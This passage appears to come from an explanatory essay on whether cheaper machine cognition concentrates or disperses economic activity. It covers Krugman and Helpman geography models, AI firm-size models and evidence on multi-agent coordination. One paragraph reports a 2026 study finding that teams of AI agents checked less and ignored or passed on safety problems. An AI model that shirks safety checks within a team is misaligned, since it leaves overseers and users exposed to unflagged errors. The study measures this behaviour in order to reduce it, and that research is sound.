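Imas and colleagues show how the two abilities interact by adding AI to an economy of fourteen people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators score only 1 on both tasks but 0.97 on coordination. Firms can sell in a large market, where the price never falls however much they produce, and in a small one, where buyers want at most 200 units. A copy of the AI costs 1, and people decline work that pays less than 0.25. Before AI arrives, coders and writers earn 4.15 each and coordinators earn 2.41.

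| Type of AI | Task skills | Coordination | AI firms in the large market | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Near the human average | Near the human average | About 7 copies each | All keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls to 2.90 and coordinators' to 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than every human | Near the human average | About 7 copies each | Specialists move to the small market and earn 0.39; coordinators work with AI and earn 0.48 |
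| Supercooperative AI | No better than the best humans | Above 1 | One giant firm | Specialists keep their jobs; some coordinators lose theirs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human | Above 1 | One giant firm | Specialists work in the small market; coordinators lose their jobs |

An AI with modest skills takes over the large market if it coordinates well enough, while an AI that outperforms everyone at every task leaves the industry with firms of about seven members. Coordinators do comparatively well while AI is skilled but bad at teamwork, and they are the first to be displaced when it learns to work in a team. Human firms can survive in the small market because it does not buy enough for a giant firm to benefit from its scale.

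The numbers depend on invented wages and skills, so only the ordering matters much. The last row describes an AI just past the threshold. Imas and colleagues do not consider what would happen to human jobs if the AI kept improving.

### When jobs disappear suddenly

People can lose their jobs suddenly in this model even when no giant firm appears. In two further examples, Imas and colleagues raise the pay that people require to 1, which is also the cost of a copy of the AI.

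In the gradual example, people and AI work in the same firm. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96, slightly below that of a human coordinator, while its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. As those skills rise, the firm gradually reduces its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to none, replacing the last of them when the AI's skills reach about 3.30.

In the sudden example, people and AI work in separate firms. The AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. At first, all twelve specialists work in teams that produce 13.8 units per member. When the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, AI firms produce slightly more than 13.8 units per copy. A person and a copy now cost the same, so every human firm becomes uncompetitive at once and specialist employment drops to zero.

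At a coordination ability of 0.85, the best size for an AI firm is only about eleven copies. Employment therefore drops well before the concentration threshold, as many small AI firms replace human ones. Falling prices could also trigger this drop, because it depends on output per unit of cost. In this model, cheaper machine cognition can thus cause abrupt job losses but cannot, by itself, make firms abruptly larger.

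The drop is so complete partly because the specialists are equally productive and require the same pay. If some were better at their work or willing to accept less, their firms would close at different times, and employment would fall in steps or gradually.

### A giant that cannot overcharge

Imas and colleagues present all of this as scenarios, not forecasts. They expect that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would prevent one firm from taking over everything. Their model leaves out limited capacity, because it assumes that firms can rent unlimited copies at a constant price. A real firm that tried to run a whole industry on AI would need so much computing that its own purchases could drive up the price.

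The assumption that matters more for economic power is that an outsider can propose to replace the entire industry at any time, and that the proposal succeeds if it leaves every worker and consumer at least as well off. This assumption keeps the giant firm from earning a profit and lets it survive only while no other arrangement would serve people better.

The giant firm is harmless in the model because rivals can enter at full size, but real challengers start small. The formula for output per worker implies that if y is 1.01, a giant with a million agents could charge about 7% more than its costs before a rival with a thousand agents could match its price. If y is 1.1, it could charge about twice its costs. These figures suggest that a firm well above the threshold would have considerable market power.

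The same assumption makes the outcome depend only on present abilities and costs. If coordination worsened and y fell below 1, small firms would immediately replace the giant. The model has no equivalent of the gap between the break point and the sustain point, which keeps Krugman's core in place after trade costs rise again. A real giant would have accumulated data, contracts and perhaps political influence by then, and might be much harder to dislodge.

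All three authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company could plausibly become such a giant, though the paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent corporate forecasts. Their affiliation is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, especially one that makes giant firms look benign, but not to doubt the proofs, which anyone can check. Koh also co-wrote both of the earlier works, so the theoretical case comes largely from one line of research rather than from independent groups reaching the same view.

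### How well AI agents work together now

*Organizing Intelligence* bases its estimate of present-day coordination on the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of swarms, or groups of agents working in parallel. Ord estimates that the exponent corresponding to y is between 0.48 and 0.68. This means that ten times as many agents achieve only about three to five times as much, as Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 475*. With these values, the formula for the best size gives firms of two to four agents.

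Ord compares a swarm of agents with a single agent that spends longer on the same problem. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens to do equally well, though it could finish in half the time. Imas and colleagues accept that the estimate probably understates the value of AI teams, since customers pay for speed. The estimate also covers only one problem at a time. A large firm has thousands of customers with separate problems, and the exponent for a single problem does not determine whether one firm with a thousand agents would serve them better than ten firms with a hundred each.

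The paper also cites tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are weak evidence about current systems. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that coordination among agents accounted for less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs. He added that when developers train agents together, the agents easily settle into working separately.

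Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggest that the benefit of working in a larger group depends heavily on the task. In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for bugs in 15 open-source programs. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that they found 266 bugs using about 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using about 6.5 million. But the coordinated group had searched more widely, and within the same parts of the code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per bug. Only 12 bugs were found by both methods, so coordination changed which bugs the agents found more than how efficiently they found them. On work that divides this easily, being in a larger group seems neither to help nor to hurt much. When tasks depended on each other, the effort needed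 to coordinate rose quickly, and some groups avoided conflict by dividing the work so completely that they hardly cooperated.

Most models did worse on a test of shared judgement reported in *Why one AI is better than four #598* (Azhar and Warren, 2026). Four agents had to choose between options. The evidence they all held pointed to the wrong one, and only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. Most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was almost always right. One model, Mythos 5, reached about 85%, and nobody knows why. Its result is a reason not to treat poor coordination as a fixed property of AI.

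Anthropic also found that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear answers, but have trouble working as equals. A firm can organise its agents as a hierarchy, which makes this less of a problem for the giant-firm argument.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four situations in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate AI agent than when one agent served everyone, and teams tended to stall as they grew. This may be evidence for large AI organisations rather than against them, because the agents had difficulty reaching agreements on behalf of separate users, and Coase's theory explains firms as a way of avoiding that kind of bargaining. In the budget simulation, a designated leader and clear priorities improved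 the results, as they might in an office.

Recent evidence weakens Hadfield and Koh's hope that agents will not shirk. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, in large part because of diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. The study measured safety rather than output, so it gives no value for y. It does show that teams made of copies of one model can have a weakness familiar from human organisations.

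Writers disagree about how long these weaknesses will last. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people to have to design AI organisations carefully, much as they build companies, but that he was wrong because AI is learning to organise group work itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large swarms will bring dramatic gains in capability. Both could be right, because a swarm that organises itself well may still gain less from its thousandth agent than from its tenth. The threshold depends on how those two gains compare.

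Imas and colleagues propose measuring directly how output changes with the number of identical AI copies when the computing per copy stays fixed. They also want statistics on firm size to include AI agents. They cite data in which companies built around AI have about 25% fewer employees than comparable start-ups, which fits their prediction that firms will shrink while AI is skilled but coordinates poorly. But a company with eight employees and four thousand agents would count as small in those data, even though it would be very large in the model.

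## The case that cheaper cognition spreads activity out

Krugman's 1991 model has no housing market, so rents don't rise when workers crowd into one region. Industry stays spread out at high trade costs only because farmers cannot move. In 1998 the economist Elhanan Helpman replaced the farmers with immovable housing and let everyone move between regions. In his model, falling trade costs cause people who had crowded together to spread out, the opposite of their effect in Krugman's.

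### Rent as the dispersion force

In Helpman's model, as in Krugman's, households spend part of their income on manufactured goods, which come in many varieties and are produced with increasing returns. They spend the rest on housing, which is in fixed supply in each region. When trade is expensive, people in thinly populated regions pay low rents but high prices for most goods, so households crowd together despite the high rents this brings. When trade is cheap, people in those regions can buy almost everything at big-city prices, and low rent becomes a good reason to leave the city.

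Akamatsu, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Scale of Agglomeration and Dispersion*, show how closely related the two models are. Let g be the gap between the local and imported shares of a region's manufacturing spending, which was 0.88 at T = 2 in the earlier example and shrinks to zero as trade becomes free. Whether the next person to move gains or loses depends on the sign of

c₀ + c₁g + c₂g².

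The constant c₀ represents forces within a region, such as rent, that do not depend on trade costs. The middle term is mainly the attraction of being near firms and customers, and the last, squared term is competition between regions for the same customers. Krugman's model has no constant, so as trade costs fall, competition fades faster than attraction and people cluster. Helpman's model has a negative constant and no squared term, so attraction fades while rent stays, and people disperse.

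The table gives the formula for three cases with σ = 5. The first uses the textbook values from Krugman's model. The second is Redding and Sturm's later version of Helpman's model, in which households spend 15% of their income on housing. The third adds a small congestion effect to Krugman's model, so that a 10% rise in a region's workforce makes life there 0.2% worse.

| Model | The next mover gains if this is positive | Trade costs at which an even split is stable |
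|---|---|---|
| Krugman | 0.18g − 0.24g² | Above 1.63 |
| Helpman | −0.15 + 0.26g | Below 1.38 |
| Krugman with congestion | −0.02 + 0.18g − 0.22g² | Above 1.51 and below 1.07 |

Very little congestion is needed to prevent Krugman's jump. If a 10% rise in the workforce makes life more than about 0.4% worse, the even split is stable at every trade cost. A household that spends a quarter of its income on rent would lose that much if its rent went up by 1.6%. The 0.4% threshold depends on the textbook values, but it suggests that a model without rents is a poor guide to whether a jump would happen. Akamatsu and colleagues cite a proof that varied tastes stabilise an even split in the same way as local housing costs.

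### Concentration that rises and then falls

In the third row of the table, activity is evenly spread when trade is expensive, concentrated when trade costs are moderate, and evenly spread again when trade is almost free. Economists call this a bell-shaped path.

The two-country model of Krugman and Venables also has a bell-shaped path, but wages cause its reversal. Workers cannot emigrate, so a country that attracts industry runs short of labour and its wages rise. While trade costs are substantial, firms accept the high wages to be near their suppliers and customers. Once goods cross the border almost for free, a firm can buy the same parts and serve the same customers from the low-wage country.

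In his 1999 work on regional inequality, Diego Puga showed that industry spreads out again at low trade costs only if workers can't move to the core. If they can, newcomers relieve the core's labour shortage and industry stays there. Gaspar and Osawa (2025) write in *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* that industry spreads out again smoothly in both Puga's model and that of Krugman and Venables.

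The bell-shaped path suggests that AI might push trade costs for some services through the range that favors clustering before most firms can relocate. Suppose the trade cost for bookkeeping fell from 2 to 1.05 in five years, while firms typically took ten years to relocate. The incentive to cluster would disappear before most of them had moved. A slower fall would give a cluster time to form, and the cluster might then last for decades before trade became cheap enough to disperse it.

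However, machine cognition could also weaken the force that brings industry back to the periphery. Low wages attract firms there only if the firms employ many people. If AI systems do most of the work and computing costs the same everywhere, cheap labour gives a region little advantage. Cheap offices and homes would still be an advantage, so Helpman's mechanism is a better reason than low wages to expect AI to disperse activity.

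### Sixteen towns instead of two regions

In a model with only two regions, a move to the suburbs looks the same as a move to another city. Akamatsu and colleagues therefore place many regions around a circle and study what happens as trade costs fall.

In Krugman's version, as trade costs fall, every second town loses its industry to its neighbours, which leaves eight centres. Further falls leave four, then two, then one. A town can gain industry in an early round and later lose it to a bigger centre further away. In Helpman's version, the population starts clustered around one town and gradually spreads along the shore until all sixteen towns are equal. A model with both dispersion forces produces several centres at first, which become fewer and wider as trade costs fall further.

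The difference comes from how far the dispersion force reaches. Rent is a local force because people pushed out of a crowded district can escape it by moving a few miles. Competition for customers is a global force because a large centre takes business from firms in all the towns it can reach. Centres can therefore survive only if they are far enough apart, and cheaper trade increases the distance required.

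Japan shows both patterns. Between 1970 and 2020, its highways grew from 1,119 to 9,050 km and its high-speed railways from 515 to 3,106 km. Over the same period, the hundred largest cities increased their share of the population by 19%, while the share of all other cities fell by 17%. But the average city became 24% less dense, and its most crowded part became 35% less dense. This does not prove that transport caused the changes, since much else changed in Japan over those fifty years. Also, in the model with both forces, the two changes happen roughly one after the other, but in Japan they happened together.

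AI could plausibly affect both forces. If it lets a bookkeeping firm serve clients in other cities, small cities face more competition from large ones. If it lets the firm's staff do more of their work from home, they can live further from the centre. A large metropolitan area might then spread into the countryside while a smaller city two hours away lost its professional firms. Activity would appear more dispersed when measured by neighbourhood but more concentrated when measured by city.

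### Learning without neighbours

High rents push people out of cities, and the advantages of being there, such as knowledge spillovers, may also shrink. A young lawyer in a large firm overhears how a partner handles a difficult client, and a programmer hears over lunch that a popular database fails under heavy load. If an AI system can supply most of this knowledge anywhere, people have less reason to pay city rents.

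Similar predictions have failed before. Victorian writers thought the railway and the telegraph would make cities obsolete, and Frances Cairncross made a comparable case for telecommunications in her 1997 book *The Death of Distance*. The result may be different this time because an AI system can provide expert knowledge itself, while a telephone only helps someone who knows which expert to call.

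Some evidence suggests that AI can spread know-how. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, but hardly at all among experienced agents. They suggest that the assistant passed on what the best agents did, which novices normally learn from colleagues. But this know-how spread within a single company, and the study did not test whether anyone had less reason to live in a city.

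The economic advantage of cities, which AI might erode, may already be smaller than it looks. City workers earn more partly because people with high earning potential move to cities. Butts, Jaworski and Kitchens (2023) corrected for this and found that the urban wage premium in the United States fell from 16.2% in 1950 to about 5% in 2010. Without the correction, other researchers estimated the 2010 premium at above 35%. If the lower figure is right, knowledge spillovers and the other benefits of cities are modest, so there is less for AI to erode.

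Output per person tends to rise with city size, roughly as a power of population with an exponent usually between 0.05 and 0.10. One forecast based on the argument that cheaper cognition spreads activity out is that by 2035 this exponent will be at least 0.01 lower than in 2025. If it fell from 0.08 to 0.07, a city ten times as large as another would go from producing about 20% more per person to about 17% more. Such a small change is hard to measure because estimates depend heavily on how city boundaries are drawn. Researchers would have to use the same method for both years, and even a clear fall could have causes other than AI.

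A sharper test would focus on young workers. Large cities raise their pay most, perhaps because they have the most to learn from others. If AI replaces that learning, the big-city pay advantage should shrink first for young workers in the industries that use AI most.

### Knowledge that travels

Gaspar and Osawa put knowledge spillovers into a model of two regions. Researchers can move between the regions, ordinary workers cannot, and firms employ researchers to improve their products. The chance of success in a region depends on

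b × (researchers in the region) + (1 − b) × (researchers in the other region),

where b is the weight of local knowledge. If b is above one half, a larger group of researchers nearby makes innovation more likely. Knowledge then acts as an agglomeration force, and freer trade never brings about a complete return to an even split. If b is below one half, researchers in the smaller region benefit more from the large group next door than that group benefits from itself. Industry gathers as trade costs fall from a high level, and disperses again when they are low enough. (If b is very low, it never gathers at all.)

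The evidence on b is indirect. Early studies of patent citations found that knowledge flows weaken quickly with distance. Later work found that even basic internet access led inventors to cite more patents from other places. Gaspar and Osawa see a historical shift towards knowledge that spreads between places, which makes the case where b is below one half worth studying.

AI plays no part in their model, and the model is hard to apply to it. If AI made every researcher's knowledge equally useful everywhere, b would be exactly one half, and a researcher's chance of success would be the same in both regions. That would remove a reason to join the larger region without giving anyone a reason to leave. For b to fall below one half, distant researchers must be more useful than nearby ones. Gaspar and Osawa justify this by arguing that large research centres suffer from congestion and can become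 too attached to old technologies. AI might ease or worsen these problems. Without them, rents or some other dispersion force would have to draw researchers away from the larger region.

Research may also be the activity that AI disperses least. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) examined 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications, and found that remote teams were consistently less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place. Major breakthroughs still spread widely, as Gaspar and Osawa observe, because inventors usually publish or patent them.

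Only a small part of the workforce does research, so most jobs could disperse even if this objection is right. The objection matters more for economic power, because the owners of a breakthrough can earn income from customers everywhere. The finding is also about human teams that worked before today's AI systems existed, so it doesn't show whether a researcher with a capable AI collaborator still needs colleagues nearby.

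### Whether dispersal could be sudden

Dispersal, like concentration, can be sudden. In one of Gaspar and Osawa's examples, with b = 0.33, activity returns smoothly to an even split as trade becomes freer. At b = 0.338, the two regions are still fairly unequal when the economy jumps to an even split. At b = 0.35, it jumps there from complete concentration in one region. Similar transitions occur when b changes and trade costs stay the same. In principle, then, a technology that gradually made knowledge less local could have little visible effect for a long time, then suddenly drive half the activity out of a research centre. But the values of b that separate smooth from sudden dispersal are too close together for any available measurement to distinguish.

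Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, predict that embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, will abruptly shift production from large plants near cheap labour to small plants near customers. They expect this to happen when the AI passes critical levels of dexterity, ability to learn new tasks, reliability, and skill at combining touch with sight.

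A small improvement in reliability could determine whether a factory needs staff on site. A production line with 50 stations, each of which works correctly 99% of the time, completes a full cycle without a failure only 60.5% of the time. At 99.9% per station the figure is 95.1%, and at 99.99% it is 99.5%. The smallest production run that covers its costs is the sum of the fixed costs and the cost of switching products, divided by the profit on each unit. If those costs total $1 million and each unit earns $10, the plant must sell 100,000 units. If robots that learn quickly cut the costs to $100,000, it needs to sell only 10,000, and a single city might buy that many.

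But a local plant that covers its costs may still be more expensive than a large, distant one. As long as some fixed costs remain, the large plant has lower costs per unit, so the local plant is cheaper only if it saves more on transport than it loses on scale. Fang and colleagues' proposition that production becomes local once the minimum run is smaller than a city's demand leaves out this comparison.

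Fang and colleagues also do not derive the sudden fall in geographic concentration. They call it a conjecture, and they state their three propositions without proofs. A single factory moves all at once when another site becomes cheaper. For the whole industry to move abruptly, many factories would have to switch at nearly the same time, although they make different products and face different wages and transport costs. In Krugman's model, they switch together because each move makes the next one more attractive. Fang and colleagues' model has no such link between firms, so their argument supports a series of moves better than a single jump.

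Their thresholds are order-of-magnitude estimates. For example, the authors put robots' dexterity in electronics assembly at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, place the threshold near 0.92, and expect the industry to cross it in five to eight years. All three are affiliated with LeTau Robotics, so they may have an interest in presenting robots as important.

In their final stage, when factories need no people, Fang and colleagues expect factories to go to dry, sunny places with stable temperatures, where machines run best. Examples include the Atacama Desert and the area around Denver. If many industries preferred the same climates, production could become concentrated again in regions that have little manufacturing now.

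### Small suppliers instead of large firms

Under Coase's theory, AI could also make firms smaller. The argument for giant firms depends on AI making work inside the firm easier to coordinate. If AI reduces the cost of dealing with other firms even more, companies will buy services they used to perform themselves.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect cheaper cognition to spread activity out in industries where knowledge changes quickly. They describe a structure shaped like an hourglass. At the top, an AI interface turns a customer's request into tasks. At the bottom, many small suppliers offer AI agents that each specialise in one kind of work. The narrow middle contains a shared protocol, which is a standard way for software to exchange requests and results, and the checks on what the agents may do.

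The protocol matters because it reduces the number of connections. If 100 suppliers each needed a custom link to every other, there would be 4,950 links to maintain. With a shared protocol, each supplier connects once, so there are only 100. Companies have tried before to build software from many separate services, but the work of keeping the services compatible often cancelled out the benefits. Klein and Wieczorek think AI agents can do much of this work by writing the connecting software and repairing it when a service changes.

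Somebody still has to check the results. In their model, the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers is proportional to

b·k^γ + d·q·k².

Here b and d are cost constants (this b is not the weight of local knowledge above). The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's work, and γ is below 1 if the same tests can serve many suppliers. If γ is 0.5, four times as many suppliers cost only twice as much to check. The second term is the cost of making sure the suppliers' results agree, and q is the fraction of suppliers that need this. This cost rises sixteenfold when the number of suppliers quadruples.

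Small suppliers can therefore replace a large firm only if γ is below 1 and few of their results have to agree. Research reports and marketing material may meet the second condition, because a customer can review one piece at a time and replace a bad supplier. Bank ledgers and safety-critical control systems do not, because one inconsistent part can make the whole thing wrong. Klein and Wieczorek's formal statement of when the hourglass fails is flawed because it makes q grow in proportion to the number of suppliers, but q is a fraction and cannot exceed 1. In practice, even a constant q makes checking expensive when a task needs many suppliers.

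Their case for small firms also depends on how fast knowledge goes out of date. A specialist in employment law can spread the cost of following new rulings over hundreds of clients, while a company with its own legal department must bear that cost alone. They expect AI to produce larger firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and routine transactions. They also expect some concentration in the middle layer, which they think a few massive companies will run.

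They describe four ways in which the hourglass could become centralised again:

- The company that runs the middle layer could gain control over identity checks, reputations or prices, and start charging suppliers for access to customers.
- An interface that keeps changing to suit each task could confuse its users, which would make a system of many suppliers hard to use.
- The cost of mistakes could stay high even when computing is almost free. An error in a $10 million contract is just as expensive however cheaply an agent drafted it.
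- Customers may want someone to take legal responsibility for the result, so firms that offer this guarantee could survive between the customers and the suppliers.

Klein and Wieczorek consider it most dangerous for one company to both control access and take on liability, because that company would look much like the integrated firm that the hourglass was supposed to replace.

They assert that γ is below 1 without estimating it, and they have not tested their predictions against data on firm sizes. They call the hourglass "economically inevitable" in one passage, although they treat it as conditional in most of the paper. They also disclose that they founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for businesses that use AI agents, so they would benefit if companies adopted such arrangements. The simulations by Paliskara and colleagues are some evidence against their argument, because agents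 that acted for separate users did worse than one agent that served everyone. A good protocol might reduce that disadvantage, but nobody has shown that one would remove it.

### When smaller firms start to use AI

AI could also disperse sales among firms without changing what each firm does. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model an economy in which firms differ in productivity and must pay a fixed cost to use AI. Large firms adopt first because they can spread this cost over more sales.

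When AI becomes cheaper, firms that already use it can produce at lower cost and take sales from the rest. Firooz and colleagues call this the usage channel, and it increases concentration. Cheaper AI also leads smaller firms to adopt it and win back some sales from the large ones. This adoption channel reduces concentration. The usage channel is stronger while few firms use AI, but the adoption channel outweighs it as more firms adopt AI. In the model, concentration (the sales share of the largest 10% of firms) therefore rises and then falls, peaking when about 15% of firms use AI.

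A Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of American businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Firooz and colleagues conclude that further adoption should reduce concentration, but 18% is only about three points above the adoption rate at which concentration peaks in their model. That is weak support for their conclusion, especially since their calibrated model reproduces an adoption rate of only 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak. Surveys also disagree widely about adoption. In one survey of senior executives in four countries, about 70% of firms reported actively using AI. By that measure, adoption would be far past the peak, unless a broader definition of adoption also moved the peak.

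The paper also compares industries in the United States. Firooz and colleagues estimate AI adoption from the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and concentration from company accounts. For 2010–2018, they find a strong relationship between adoption and concentration. If one industry's share of AI job advertisements rose by one standard deviation more than another's, its leading firm typically gained about 8 percentage points more market share, and its HHI rose by about 30% more. A 30% increase would take an HHI from 1,000 to 1,300. For 2019–2025, the relationships between adoption and both measures of concentration are close to zero and statistically insignificant.

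This change fits the idea that smaller firms are catching up, but it is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. In the later data there is no relationship between AI and concentration, whereas the model predicts a negative one after the peak. Adoption was presumably below 15% for most of those years, a level at which the model still predicts rising concentration. The company accounts come from Compustat, a database of mainly listed companies, so they miss most of the small firms that are supposed to be catching up. The paper is a draft marked incomplete, and it includes the caveat that the correlations do not necessarily show cause and effect.

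Markups, the ratio of price to cost, follow a different pattern. Industries with a larger increase in AI job advertisements also had a larger increase in markups, by about 5% for each standard deviation in 2010–2018 and 4% in 2019–2025. The earlier figure is statistically significant only at the 10% level. In the model, markups rise when AI itself becomes cheaper, because firms that use it pass on only part of their savings to customers. If adoption rises instead because AI becomes easier to introduce, the average markup eventually falls, because smaller firms with lower markups gain sales.

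Cheaper machine cognition could therefore spread sales over more firms while increasing market power, the reverse of the case in *Organizing Intelligence* where a giant firm supplies a whole market without making a profit. A competition authority that looked only at the HHI would see an improvement while customers got a shrinking share of the savings from AI. The model also assumes that new AI suppliers can enter the market freely until none of them earns more than its entry cost. If a few suppliers could keep others out, they might take much of the gain, even if the firms that buy from them shared the remaining sales evenly.

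## The case that concentration would be gradual

Cheaper cognition might also concentrate activity gradually. In Krugman's model, manufacturing workers are identical and care only about real wages, so once the even split becomes unstable, the last worker has at least as good a reason to move as the first. But some real workers would leave Leeds for a 1% raise, while others would stay at half the pay because their parents live nearby.

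### When people differ

Economists often describe such differences with a logit rule, which converts a region's advantage into the share of people who choose it. Let λ be the share of people in region 1, and let Δu(λ) be how much better region 1 is for someone with no attachment to either region. Then

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δu(λ)/β)),

where β measures the spread of tastes. When β is close to zero, almost everyone picks the better region. When β is large, a modest advantage sways few people. The rule rearranges to

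Δu(λ) = β ln(λ/(1−λ)).

The left side is the advantage that region 1 offers when its share is λ, and the right side is the advantage it needs to keep that share. The slope of the right side is β/(λ(1−λ)), which equals 4β at an even split. Suppose a few extra people move to region 1 from an even split. If the slope of Δu at that point is below 4β, the region's advantage grows by less than it needs to keep them, and they drift back, so the even split is stable. If people are identical, β is zero and any positive slope makes the even split unstable.

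The example of two bars with a hundred regulars shows how this affects a jump. The left bar's advantage is 20(1 − c)(λ − ½) points, where c is the cost of queueing, so its slope in λ is 20(1 − c). If β is 1, a one-point advantage would attract 73% of the regulars, and the even split now survives until c falls to 0.8.

| Queueing cost c | People in the busier bar, identical regulars | People in the busier bar, varied tastes |
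|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.79 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 86 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 99 |

When the regulars' tastes vary, the crowd shifts continuously, although 19 people cross the street as c falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Those who cross early hardly mind which bar they use, and each later one needs a stronger reason to switch. If service slows down again, they cross back at the same values of c.

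Varied tastes do not always prevent a jump. Let λ = ½ + x, where x is region 1's lead over an even split. To keep that lead, region 1 needs an advantage of about 4βx + (16/3)βx³, and it offers about sx + rx³. Once s exceeds 4β, people start to move. If r is smaller than 16β/3, the needed advantage soon matches the offered one, and the movement stops at a modest lead. If r is larger, the growing region offers more than enough to overcome people's attachments, and the economy jumps. In the bars r is zero, so the change is smooth.

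In Krugman's model r is positive near the break point. A numerical solution with the textbook values (σ = 5 and μ = 0.4) and logit tastes gives three cases, with β measured as a proportion of real income:

- Below a β of about 0.025, a smaller jump survives. At 0.022 it occurs when T falls to 1.5 instead of 1.63, and it takes one region from half of manufacturing to about four fifths.
- Between about 0.025 and 0.04, one region pulls ahead smoothly.
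- Above about 0.04, the even split is stable at every trade cost.

These values of β are small. At 0.025, a region with 1% higher real wages would attract 60% of all workers, and at 0.04 it would attract 56%. Most people probably care more than that about where they live, which suggests that the textbook jump would not happen in a real population. But the textbook forces are weak, and a cluster with stronger ones could overcome more attachment to place.

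The value of 0.04 matches the earlier congestion threshold because logit tastes have the same effect as a penalty of β ln λ that rises with a region's population.

### Small changes to the model

*Taste Heterogeneity, Labour Mobility and Economic Geography*, by Thisse and Tabuchi, adds logit tastes to a model in which some workers cannot move. It finds that concentration rises and then falls smoothly as trade becomes cheaper. In the model, the slope of the wage advantage is Cτ(τ* − τ), where τ is the cost of shipping one unit and C and τ* are constants. The slope is zero under free trade, rises as τ increases, and then falls back to zero at τ*. Industry is unevenly distributed only at trade costs where the slope exceeds 4β. Without varied tastes, the same model gives either an even split or complete concentration, which Russek (2008), in *Taste heterogeneity, labor mobility and economic geography*,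 calls "bang-bang" outcomes.

Russek also corrects their account of regions that are unequal to begin with. If one region is more pleasant, it has more than half of the mobile workers, and its lead grows gradually, without a break point, as trade costs fall from a high level. However, a second stable outcome, with most workers in the less pleasant region, can exist at intermediate trade costs. An economy that was there for historical reasons could shift suddenly when that outcome ceased to exist.

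Gradual concentration is not necessarily good. Russek calculates that, in this unequal case, the market concentrates industry more than a welfare-maximising planner would when trade costs are high, and less when they are low.

The direction of the change depends on who can move. Gaspar (2024), in *Heterogeneity, trade integration and spatial inequality*, lets everyone migrate and makes varied tastes the only dispersion force. With logit tastes, the even split is then stable if

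β > (2σ − 1)(1 − φ) / ((σ − 1)(2σ − 1 + φ)), where φ = T^(1−σ).

The right side shrinks as trade becomes cheaper, so cheaper trade can only make an even split more stable. With σ = 5 and β = 0.1, one region is larger when T is above about 1.15, and its lead shrinks continuously to zero as T falls to that level.

This conflicts with Murata (2003). *Product diversity, taste heterogeneity, and geographic distribution of economic activities* found that cheaper trade could first concentrate industry geographically and later disperse it. Gaspar attributes the difference to Murata setting σ to 1.25. The initial concentration requires a σ below about 1.71, but estimates for real economies are more likely to lie between 5 and 10.

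Even with identical workers, whether concentration is sudden depends on how people spend. Pflüger (2003), in *A Simple, Analytically Solvable, Chamberlinian Agglomeration Model*, built a close relative of Krugman's model in which each person spends a fixed amount on manufactures, whatever their income. The model therefore lacks one force in Krugman's, in which higher earnings in the growing region raise demand for its manufactures. It still has two other agglomeration forces, but the split between regions goes from even to uneven gradually. Pflüger suggests that this may describe some real clustering better than a sudden jump does.

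Pflüger and Suedekum, in *On Pitchforks and Tomahawks*, stay closer to the original. They let manufacturing's share of spending vary with prices and find a smooth, easily reversible transition for a wide range of parameters. The title describes the shapes formed by plotting stable and unstable outcomes against trade costs. The pitchfork's outer prongs spread gradually from the even split, while the tomahawk's blade overlaps the range in which the even split is still stable, so the economy has to jump.

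Other changes can make concentration sudden again. In *When skilled and unskilled labor are mobile*, how mobile unskilled workers are determines whether the model gives a pitchfork or a tomahawk, and if they are very mobile, complete concentration is the only stable outcome. In *Economic Geography and Structural Change*, partial concentration is never stable. The only stable outcomes are an even split and full concentration, and under some conditions both are stable.

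Modest changes in a model's assumptions determine whether concentration is sudden or gradual, so either result in a single model is weak evidence about a real economy. It would help to measure whether the gains from moving to a region grow or shrink as it pulls ahead, but the models that economists have applied to AI so far do not provide that measurement.

### Gains that run out

In *Silicon Valley locational clusters*, the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled firms entering an industry one at a time and asked when a single place ends up with the whole industry. The answer depends on whether the gains from clustering have an upper limit.

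Suppose a coin toss decides which of two towns each new firm prefers, and that preference is worth 3 points. Every firm already in a town makes it 1 point more attractive. Once a town leads by four firms, even new firms that prefer the other town choose the leader. The coin tosses are certain to produce such a lead eventually, and every new firm then chooses the same town.

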